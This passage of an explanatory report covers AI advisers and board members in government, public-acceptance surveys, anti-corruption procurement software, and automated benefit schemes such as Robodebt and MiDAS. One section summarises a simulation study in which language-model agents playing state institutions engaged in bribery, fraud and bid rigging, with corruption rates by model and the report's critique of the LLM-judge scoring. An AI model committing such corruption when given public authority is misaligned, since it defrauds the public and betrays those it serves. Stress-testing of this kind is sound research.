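SKAI's vote probably does not count in law. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. Directors owe duties to the company and can be sued for losses they cause by breaching them. SKAI has no money to pay damages and, like Diella, cannot be a defendant. The board can ask for SKAI's opinion and record it in the minutes as a vote, but it does not count towards a majority.

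The difference would matter in a close vote, though nobody needs to settle the point while the human directors agree. If six human directors split three to three and SKAI's vote broke the tie, the losing side could argue that the resolution had never passed, and a contract signed under it might be open to challenge.

SKAI and the other board members seem to have agreed so far. Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, gave the only public summary of SKAI's votes in January 2026. SKAI had taken part in six meetings with three to seven items each, so it had voted on between 18 and 42 items. It voted "for" on practically all of them, as did the other members, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026).

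This record is hard to interpret. Managers rarely call a vote they expect to lose, so a human director's record might look much the same. But SKAI may also tend to approve whatever the board usually approves, because it works from 17 years of the board's decisions. Any items on which SKAI did not vote "for" would be the most informative, but Ospanov did not describe any.

The official list of directors also suggests that SKAI has no legal seat. The government removed one director, Yerbolat Dosayev, in March 2026. Kazinform, the national news agency, then listed the six remaining directors, all of them human, using the state's depository of financial reports.

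Nurlan Zhakupov, the fund's chief executive, had called SKAI's arrival "a quantum leap", and the government had promised that SKAI would reduce the influence of "human factors" on the fund. In November 2026 anti-corruption officers detained Zhakupov and the head of the national railway company on suspicion of a corruption offence, and a court authorised their arrest, as Qazinform's *Kazakhstan Temir Zholy gets new chairman* (2026) reports. No court had tried the case when the government replaced Zhakupov on 1 December, a change covered in Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026). Neither report connects SKAI with the suspected offence. SKAI's published role was to give opinions on agenda items, and board members see mainly what managers show them, so it would be a poor tool for finding something a manager wanted to hide.

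### Advisers in Romania, Italy and Bulgaria

Romania had an AI adviser before any of these. In March 2023 Prime Minister Nicolae Ciucă introduced ION, a tall mirrored column with a voice, as an honorary adviser. Its software was meant to collect what Romanians wrote on social media and on a dedicated website, sort the messages by topic and summarise them for the government. Like other measures of opinion based on online posts, ION's summaries could be skewed, because people who post about politics are not a representative sample and an organised group can post a great deal. Ciucă left office three months later under a coalition agreement, and no government decision is known to have followed from ION's summaries.

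Acqui Terme, an Italian spa town of 19,000 people, has the best-documented adviser of the three. Its mayor, Danilo Rapetti, also runs a robotics company and builds chatbots for his own use, including one for legal advice. In 2026 he built another, called Eva Statiella, based on ChatGPT and supplied with the town's statutes, history and dialect. In June, Open's *Si chiama Eva Statiella, l'assessora creata con l'Ai ad Acqui Terme* (2026) reported that it would become a member of the town's executive, responsible for AI, digital services and "humanisation". Rapetti wanted to learn what might happen once such systems had an active role in decisions.

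The decree that followed gave Eva Statiella a more modest role, as a consultative digital member that takes no part in decisions, because Italian law does not let a town appoint someone without legal capacity to public office. According to Il Post's *L'assessora virtuale del comune di Acqui Terme, in Piemonte* (2026), Eva Statiella does not count towards the quorum and cannot represent the town, and residents can consult it only by appointment and through the mayor. It processes the discussion at executive meetings and comments when asked. Rapetti also consulted it while a supermarket developer was presenting a project. The organiser of a local beauty contest asked for it as a judge, and it produced an opinion on each contestant.

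Opposition councillors raised concerns about cybersecurity and personal data. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Rapetti replied that the system handles only public documents, information that could be published, and anonymous or non-personal data. He also said that it runs on a separate server. But for the beauty contest, the bot received the contestants' pictures and recordings of their statements, which are personal data even if every contestant agreed to their use. It is also unclear how a separate server would protect anything the bot sends to ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's systems.

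Bulgaria's version is the least formal. At a technology conference in Sofia in June 2026, Ivan Vasilev, the minister for innovation and digital transformation, asked a humanoid robot called Robert to be his adviser, and it accepted. Robert became the first member of a council made up entirely of AI systems, which will offer analyses and questions on long-term topics such as education and the labour market. BNT's *Minister of Innovation and Digital Transformation Establishes a Council of Robots* (2026) reports that the council cannot make decisions and that the minister remains responsible. The ministry told the Bulgarian news site Actualno that it had chosen not to follow Albania's model because it wanted an adviser, not robots in public office.

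The ministry also argued that a robot does not lobby. However, according to AZERTAC's *Innovation ministry to create advisory council of robots* (2026), Vasilev planned to invite another robot, Sophia, and to ask robot developers from around the world to contribute. Those developers can lobby, and they have an interest in the policies of a ministry that promotes their industry.

The five cases compare as follows.

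| Case | Title | Legal power | Responsible person | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, National AI System and 32 advisers | Advisory cabinet member; Cabinet AI Advisor | Recommends; its part in issuing decisions is unclear | The ministers | No examples of advice |
| Kazakhstan, SKAI | Independent digital board member | A vote of doubtful legal effect | The human directors | "For" on practically all items at six meetings |
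| Romania, ION | Honorary adviser | None | The prime minister | No known decision |
| Acqui Terme, Eva Statiella | Consultative digital member of the executive | None | The mayor | Comments at meetings; opinions in a beauty contest |
| Bulgaria, council of robots | Informal advisory council | None | The minister | None announced |

### AI candidates for office

Two men have tried to bring software into office through an election, both in 2024. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let VIC, a chatbot he had built with ChatGPT, make all the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter, and therefore only a person, could run. The county clerk put Miller's own name on the ballot, and he received 327 of about 11,000 votes in the August primary. In Britain, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for parliament in Brighton Pavilion as "AI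 Steve", an avatar that would discuss policy with residents and collect their views. Endacott was the legal candidate and would have cast the votes in parliament himself. He came last, with 179 votes. The results are weak evidence of public opinion about AI, since both men were little-known outsiders.

### Whether people accept decisions by AI

Survey experiments give better evidence. They describe different ways of making a decision to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers. In a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich, described in the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), participants consistently regarded decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate, but were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants would approve of a system that gave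 AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. On paper, SKAI had one vote in seven when it joined, or about 14%.

These results suggest that people accept an AI adviser more easily than an AI minister. But they do not show how much people care about human involvement compared with other things they want from a government. *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) measured this with an online panel of 2,143 people in the UK. Participants saw pairs of systems for processing work visas, all of which used AI to some degree, and picked the one they preferred. The researchers varied the systems' features at random to estimate how much each one changed a system's chance of being chosen.

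| Change to the visa system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 percentage points |
| The algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 points |
| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 points |
| Each application costs £1,000 instead of £10 | −20 points |

Human involvement helped, but it did little to make up for a system's other faults, and accuracy mattered more than four times as much. For parking permits awarded according to need, where officials had wide discretion, people slightly preferred a system in which officials made only a quarter of the decision. Perhaps they worried about favouritism, although participants in the experiment were not asked why.

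There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The survey took place in December 2019, before most people had used a language model. It also told participants how accurate each system was, which the public rarely knows about real systems. People who don't know a system's accuracy may rely more on whether an official is involved.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, examined how people respond to learning more about the risks of AI. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK, who each read three short descriptions of public tasks: collecting tax, approving welfare benefits and assessing risk in bail decisions. In some descriptions officials did the work, while in others AI did routine parts of it. The descriptions with AI listed its benefits, and some also included a warning.

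Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also increased people's feeling that they had lost control over government decisions, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The warnings had much larger effects. People who read that the state might become dependent on AI scored 5.43 for loss of control, against 4.14 for those who read about officials. Warnings that decisions would be hard to challenge or understand had almost as large an effect, and all three warnings reduced trust below that of people who read about officials. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

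Wuttke and colleagues describe a risk of "failure by success", in which a government introduces AI, people like the faster service, and support falls later as they notice what they have given up. The experiment makes that plausible but does not quite show it. The descriptions of officials at work did not warn about backlogs, bias or mistakes, so the experiment compares AI, with its faults pointed out, to officials whose faults were not mentioned. Participants also answered minutes after reading, whereas the theory is about years of experience.

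The surveys mostly leave vague what human involvement means, which can range from a full review to a signature. *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (2026) used a more realistic setting. Its 43 participants renewed an identity card and applied for social housing at a kiosk that appeared to be automated. For some, AI decided alone; for others, a person supervised it; and for the rest, a person decided with AI advice. Ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but the groups were too small for this to mean much. In interviews, participants wanted human oversight to be more than symbolic. They asked for a chance to explain their circumstances before the decision and for a conversation afterwards that would help them appeal.

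## Software against corruption in public purchasing

Albania wants AI to evaluate the bids for public contracts but has not yet built the system. Brazil, Ukraine and China have used software against corruption for years, mostly to flag tenders or officials for a person to investigate. How well such software works depends on where in a purchase the corruption happens, because it can only examine what someone has recorded.

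### Where corruption enters a purchase

When an authority decides what to buy, a corrupt official may order something useless or far more than is needed. Software can compare the quantity and expected price with those of past purchases. In Brazil, an alert led auditors to a federal tender that priced half-litre bottles of water at R$147.65 each, Jornal Panorama Minas reported. But software cannot determine whether a town needs a new bridge, and it has no bids to examine if the official avoids a competition. The Accounting Chamber of Ukraine (2026), the state's auditor, found that 88.4% of public purchases, representing 27.7% of the total expected value, bypassed Prozorro, the national electronic tendering system.

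The authority then writes the specification. An official who wants a particular firm to win can write its product's features into the requirements, or demand a certificate that few of its rivals hold. A text search can find such clauses, but someone with technical knowledge still has to judge whether, for example, a hospital has a good reason to ask for an unusual scanner.

A short bidding deadline favours a firm that already knows about the tender. UNN's *Twin procedures and supplementary agreements* describes a less obvious trick from Ukraine, where an authority could negotiate directly with a supplier after cancelling a tender twice. Some authorities announced several identical tenders at once to reach two cancellations sooner. Software can detect short deadlines and duplicate tenders, but not an official reading one firm's bid to another over the phone.

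During evaluation, an official can disqualify the lowest bidder over a minor fault in its paperwork and overlook the same fault in a favourite's. Firms can also rig the contest by agreeing who will win, while the others submit cover bids, which they intend to lose. Ukraine's competition authority looks for bids from the same IP address, which suggests that supposed rivals shared an internet connection.

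The last opportunity for corruption comes after the contract is signed, when a firm that won with a low bid can recover the money through a price rise. Software can count contract changes, but the official explanations may not show what was changed. StateWatch, a Ukrainian watchdog, examined contracts in which officials had justified changes as improvements in quality, and found that most of the changes concerned bank details, tax codes and other administrative matters. Prozorro now has two automatic indicators for suspicious changes.

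AI tools are least common at this late stage. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, cites a 2025 OECD survey of AI in procurement in which 54% of the systems supported planning and preparation, 31% the tender itself, and only 4% operational processes.

### Warning signs and collusion screens

A warning sign is a recorded feature that is more common in corrupt tenders than in honest ones. The usual examples are single bids, short deadlines and late contract changes. A sign is less useful when it appears in most tenders. According to Transparency International Ukraine's *Public procurement without the hype*, open auctions in Ukraine attracted an average of 1.26 bidders in 2024, and only 19.4% of construction tenders attracted two or more. A rule that flagged every construction tender without a second bidder would flag about four in five of them, which would barely help an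 auditor choose which to investigate. A single bid after a very short deadline is more informative.

Collusion screens look at the bids themselves. A common one is the coefficient of variation, which measures how far apart the bids are relative to their size:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the bids ÷ mean bid

Bids of 100, 101 and 102 have a mean of 101 and a standard deviation of 1, so the coefficient of variation is about 1%. Bids of 80, 100 and 125 have a mean of 101.7 and a standard deviation of 22.5, which gives about 22%. Competing firms have different costs and make different guesses about their rivals, so their bids tend to spread out. In a cartel, the losers only need to bid a little more than the agreed winner.

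Close bids are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove collusion. Honest road builders may bid similar amounts because they buy asphalt from the same plant or work from a budget that the authority published. A cartel that knows about the screen can also evade it by adding one very high bid. Investigators therefore look for other evidence, such as messages between the firms or a long series of tenders in which they took turns winning.

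Machine learning can combine several screens. *Transnational Machine Learning with Screens for Flagging Bid-Rigging Cartels* (Huber, Imhof and Ishii, 2022) tested models on tenders from Okinawa in Japan, where the authorities had uncovered a cartel. The models, which were trained on tenders from the same place, classified 88% to 93% of them correctly. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers trained a model on Swiss tenders and tested it on Japanese ones, or the reverse, because honest Japanese bids resembled rigged Swiss bids on some screens.

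Even a model that works well in its own country can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged, and that the model correctly classifies 90% of the rigged tenders and 90% of the honest ones. It will flag 45 rigged tenders and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong.

### ALICE in Brazil

Brazil's federal comptroller, CGU, began developing ALICE in 2014. *ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and colleagues, describes how the software works. Each day it collects about 500 tenders from official purchasing sites and applies 37 automated tests. Some tests search the documents for wording that might restrict competition. Others check firms against government databases, including lists of companies banned from public contracts. Another compares prices with those the government has paid before. The software relies mostly on fixed rules, with some machine learning.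 It emails its findings to auditors, who confirm or reject them.

In 2020 ALICE sent 1,276 alerts and CGU opened 77 preventive audits, about one for every 17 alerts. According to OECD's *Robot Alice*, alerts between 2019 and 2022 led authorities to suspend or cancel tenders worth more than R$9.7 billion. CGU counted only R$1.3 billion as a financial benefit in those years. This is the better measure of the benefit, because an authority can correct a suspended tender and run it again. For 2025 alone, CGU's *Relatório de Gestão 2025* (2026) credits ALICE with contributing to 70 financial benefits worth R$2.98 billion.

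CGU calculates these benefits itself, and the figures don't show what its auditors would have found without ALICE. The auditors would probably have found much less before the contracts were signed, because they previously had to find bad tenders by searching the official gazette or waiting for a complaint.

Dantas and Martins (2022), in *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, checked how often the alerts were right. Of the 17 alerts that CGU's auditors had examined in 2021 at three state technology and telecommunications companies, 13 were false alarms, about such things as lift maintenance and LED lamps. The study counted the other four as sound, though auditors were still examining one of them. The remaining three led to changes worth R$18.4 million, of which R$16.5 million came from a single tender for a data centre.

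Seventeen alerts at three companies are too few to give an error rate for ALICE as a whole. State companies also follow a different purchasing law from ministries, and the study attributes some of the false alarms to tests that did not allow for this. Still, the results show that a tool can be worth having even when three out of four of its alerts are wrong, because one auditor usually deals with an alert within seven working days and the savings equalled about 60 years of an auditor's salary.

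ALICE had no test for collusion when Borges and colleagues described it in 2025. Brazil's competition authority, Cade, has a separate tool called Cérebro ("brain"), which looks for cover bids, firms that take turns winning, and similar text or hidden data in bidders' files. Dantas and Martins report that it supplied the leads for a 2018 operation in which Cade found suspicious behaviour by 13 firms, evidence of collusion in 50 tenders and signs of coordination in more than 4,700. They do not report how many of Cérebro's other leads produced no evidence of collusion.

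### Prozorro and Dozorro in Ukraine

Ukraine's public purchasing platform, Prozorro, publishes tenders and bids online so that outsiders can check them. A network of civic groups called Dozorro ("watchdog") looks for suspicious purchases and reports them to the authorities. In October 2018 the State Audit Service began checking tenders automatically against 35 fixed indicators. Volodymyr Flionts, who was developing a different tool for Dozorro, argued that corrupt officials would learn the indicators and keep their tenders just short of triggering them.

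His team used machine learning instead. At the launch of the test version, Transparency International Ukraine (2018) explained that 20 experts had reviewed about 3,500 tenders and judged whether each carried risks, without seeing the buyer's name or the amount. The software learned from their answers and sent suspicious tenders to the civic groups, then learned from the groups' verdicts too. In the test, it helped to find 26% more tenders with an unfounded choice of winner, 37% more with groundless disqualifications and 298% more with signs of collusion.

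The announcement gave no counts behind these percentages, and a rise of 298% could mean going from 5 cases to 20. The software had also learned to identify what experts find suspicious, rather than what courts have found corrupt. Delo.ua's 2026 article *Украинская система Prozorro стала одним из самых успешных AI-антикоррупционных кейсов Европы* still presents the 26% and 37% as achievements of the system, along with savings of about $6 billion since 2017. It does not separate the effect of machine learning from that of publishing tenders.

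Flagging a risky purchase also achieves little if nobody acts in time. In 2024 Ukraine's state auditors began more than 81.8% of their checks after the contract had been signed and published, on average almost two months after publication. New risk indicators introduced that September prompted 1.25% of new checks in October, 61.35% in December and 20.88% the following April, so auditors were not using them consistently. Transparency International Ukraine's *Public procurement 2025* found that the auditors checked nearly 11,000 purchases that year but still did too little to prevent violations or focus on serious ones.

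### Screening officials in China

China has used software to screen officials as well as purchases. In 2019 the South China Morning Post described a system called Zero Trust, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies. It compared records from more than 150 databases to find, for example, unusual property transfers or irregularities in construction projects and land purchases. Since 2012 it had helped catch 8,721 officials in 30 counties and cities. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

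The number is large, but it leaves out the innocent officials whom the system flagged, so it does not measure the system's accuracy. One of the researchers acknowledged that the system explained its conclusions poorly, and a person had to check the evidence. Several local governments had already stopped using it. In 2026 Reuters reported that China was also using AI to detect corruption in public bidding, which is closer to what ALICE does.

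### From flagging a tender to awarding a contract

All these tools flag cases for people to investigate. Brazil provides the best evidence that such flagging is worthwhile, though most of it comes from the agency that runs the tool. None of it shows that software could award contracts honestly. Mistakes in awarding contracts would also do more harm, because an honest firm would lose the contract, while a false alarm from ALICE wastes some days of an auditor's time.

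The two jobs also have opposite requirements for secrecy. Dantas and Martins did not list ALICE's tests because publishing them would help people evade detection. Bidders need to know how an authority will judge their bids, but this lets a dishonest firm write its bid to suit the criteria. Brojka also warns that a model trained on past awards could learn to favour the firms that corrupt officials had favoured.

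Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) tested how AI systems behave when they hold public power. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, they simulated governments in which language-model agents played institutions such as the treasury, parliament and central bank. Each government had 21 to 28 agents, each with its own goals and powers. A separate game master passed on their messages and worked out the consequences of their actions.

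The researchers tested six models under three arrangements, which they labelled communist, socialist and federal. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored each of the transcripts' 28,112 segments for corruption. A run counted as corrupt if at least one segment passed the threshold. The table gives the share of runs with what the study calls core corruption, which includes bribery, fraud and bid rigging.

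| Model | Central planning, concentrated executive ("communist") | Elected parliament, mixed economy ("socialist") | Separate branches of government ("federal") |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except when a model is capable enough to fail under every structure. Their results support this only weakly. GPT-5 mini did worst under central planning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under separate branches, so the effect of the structure depended on the model. Capability does not explain the exception either, because the small Qwen model that failed in every run is far less capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each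 percentage is also based on only 8 to 12 runs.

The scoring adds further doubt. On a sample of 200 segments, people agreed with 82% of the judge's corruption flags, and the judge caught 74% of the segments that people considered corrupt. The researchers infer that their rates are slightly too low. That may be true for segments, but runs average more than 150 segments, and one mistaken flag can make a whole run count as corrupt. The judge may also flag descriptions of corruption as corrupt acts. One of the scoring guide's examples is a report of fuel smugglers bribing transport officers, which an honest agent might write while investigating the bribery.

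A simulation like this can show that a model is capable of misconduct before anyone gives it a budget. It cannot predict how often the model would misbehave in a real purchasing office, where the money is real and the agent's task is narrower than playing the treasury. Vedanta and Kumaraguru recommend such stress tests before any government gives agents authority, along with enforceable rules, logs and human oversight of important actions. A bad result would be a good reason to hold a system back, but it is harder to rely on a reassuring one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no core corruption in ten runs of the "socialist" government, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. The same model failed in six of ten runs of the "federal" government.

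## Fixed rules that raise debts and stop payments

Some benefit systems automatically raise a debt, add a penalty or stop a payment, unlike the tools that flag tenders for an auditor. The recipient then has to get the decision undone. Such a system needs only data matching and a fixed rule, which is what Australia used in Robodebt, the largest failure of this type.

### How Robodebt invented debts

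Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to Centrelink, the benefits agency, while the tax office held totals for longer periods, often a whole year. Centrelink's parent, the Department of Human Services, could compare the two. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes income averaging, in which the department's software spread the tax office's total evenly over the period and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If the averaged income exceeded what the person had reported, the software calculated an overpayment.

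A simplified example shows what could go wrong. Suppose that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by half of any income above $100:

benefit = 500 − 0.5 × (income − 100)

A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on the benefit, with no income. She is entitled to 13 × $500, or $6,500, and receives it. Her tax record shows $20,800 for the year, an average of $800 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. Someone with that income would get only $150 a fortnight, or $1,950 over 13 fortnights. The software therefore calculates a debt of $4,550, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

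Averaging gives the right answer when earnings are steady. But people usually claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or fallen, so averaging moves wages from the months when they worked into the months when they claimed. This is how people who had worked for part of the year came to be given large false debts. The error can occasionally favour the recipient. If someone on the benefit all year earns nothing one fortnight and $200 the next, her average income of $100 would not reduce her benefit, but her actual earnings would reduce it by $50 every second fortnight.

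Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the later Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation (*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*) that students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years do not coincide. A student might work full-time from July and start a course in February, all within one tax year. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017. He told ANU Reporter (*Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*) he had thought at the time that officials could not possibly be doing it.

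A mismatch between two records is a good reason to make inquiries, and officials had previously been able to ask employers for the fortnightly figures. Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient to explain the mismatch, and if she did not provide enough information, the software's figure became her debt. This moved the burden of proof from the agency claiming the money to the person who supposedly owed it. The scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years before. Others had moved and never saw the department's letter.

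The government collected the debts by reducing later benefits, keeping tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026). The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

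### The legal warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 officials told ministers in writing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the document on 20 February and asked for the proposal to go forward.

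By 3 March the cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The budget package that included the scheme was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he knew about the averaging and the earlier advice but did not ask why the advice had apparently changed.

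Recipients who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous decisions at the tribunal's first level rejected averaging while the scheme continued. Each decision corrected only one person's debt, so the department could accept the ruling and keep using the same software to calculate other people's debts.

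APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a digest of the commission's report, records heavy public criticism of the scheme by the end of 2016. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, responded partly by using recipients' information in the media to discourage critics, which the commission called an abuse of power. The commission considered the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality to be apparent by the beginning of 2017, but the government continued it for almost three more years.

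Court cases brought the scheme to an end. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. The same month, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, it conceded that her debt was not valid. Other recipients filed a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position.

### The Royal Commission, the settlements and the officials

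The government first settled the class action for A$112 million, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, this sum was interest on money taken from people, and the government also agreed not to pursue certain invalid debts.

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Albanese quoted the commission's verdict in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which was that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

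The inquiry also published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. The documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or did not care, and that they knew of the likely harm or disregarded it. Two recipients, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the first settlement on this basis.

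In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more: A$475 million in compensation, A$60 million to administer it and A$13.5 million in legal costs. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland said this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. No court tried the misfeasance claim, though Beach thought it was stronger from 2017 onwards, once the problems were known.

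Most people who had paid money towards a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who want more must submit evidence, and can receive up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to that death. About 116,000 people had registered. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after Robodebt began.

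The Royal Commission had referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* names them as Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while preparing the 2015 cabinet submission. The investigators cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption and did not refer anyone for criminal charges.

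### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of owing money, as in Robodebt, and also of fraud. The agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013, after a recession in which unemployment peaked at 15.3% and the agency came to owe the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the Ford School (2024).

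MiDAS compared claims with employers' records. Workers who sued in the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* said it could spread a worker's wages for a quarter evenly over the weeks, so that money earned before a layoff seemed to overlap with benefits paid after it. This was averaging again, over a shorter period. The system then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information. If the person didn't answer within ten days, it could automatically rule that they had committed fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended.

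Fraud requires intent, which neither a discrepancy between two records nor an unanswered questionnaire can establish. Yet the penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, on top of repayment and interest, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could lead to a bill for $5,000 before interest. The agency collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds. It also ran MiDAS on old claims, some from as early as 2007.

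The well-known 93% error rate came from an internal state review of more than 20,000 fraud claims, as Bridge Magazine reported. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that the rate applied to findings no person had reviewed. The system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017), but people did review some of those. By early 2017 the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 findings were false. Someone wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

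According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor separately found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice, so they missed the deadline to appeal. People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so the appeals alone would not give a reliable error rate, but the state's own review produced almost the same figure.

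A class action filed in 2015 took more than eight years to finish. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the state could owe the claimants money for violating their constitutional rights, and the attorney general settled for $20 million that October. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, Bridge Michigan (2024) reported. According to the AI Incident Database, about 40,000 people had been accused but about 8,100 appeared eligible, because the settlement covered only those whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015. Split among them, the $20 million comes to less than $2,500 each before lawyers' fees.

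### A changed law and an unchanged program

Software can make unlawful decisions even when its data are correct. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework sets tasks for people on unemployment benefits, such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. People who repeatedly miss these tasks enter a "penalty zone", where they lose one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. The third cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

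Until April 2022, the law required the department to impose the penalty if an official found no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response. It might not be if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but turned up later that day.

Nobody changed the software, so the system still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without an excuse, and no one considered the second question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces this to a misunderstanding within the employment department. The policy staff thought the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording required. The department said the amendment was meant to reflect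 existing practice.

The result was 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, between April 2022 and July 2024. Nobody can say how many would have kept their payments, because no official made the decision the law required. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the main employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,964 in total, an average of about A$1,450. The Ombudsman still found the process unfair, because anyone seeking more had to find old records to prove what the government's mistake had cost them.

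The 964 people were affected under a single provision. Another cancels a suspended payment if the recipient does not get back in touch within four weeks. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, an IT fault generally caused these cancellations to happen too early between December 2020 and December 2025. The Ombudsman's second report cites a September 2025 analysis published by the Guardian that put the number of people whose payments were illegally cancelled at more than 300,000.

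The department resumed the four-week cancellations on 26 October 2026, along with suspensions for refusing work. It started inviting people to claim compensation the same month, and usually accepts a written statement as evidence of lost benefits. The other penalties remain paused until early 2027. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Duggan, promised human involvement in key decisions and said officials would exercise discretion where the law requires it.

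### Child benefit and the missing return flights

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC could not reliably tell when a family had moved abroad. In 2024 it tested a method in which the Home Office matched claimants against airline data and identified those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks.

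The test went well. Experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK, which cleared 12% of the matches. Of the people HMRC then contacted, 61% were ineligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). These people made up 54% of all the matches investigated.

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry because it had to use temporary staff and considered the check too complicated for them. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. As in the test, HMRC suspended the payment as soon as it opened an enquiry and asked for evidence afterwards.

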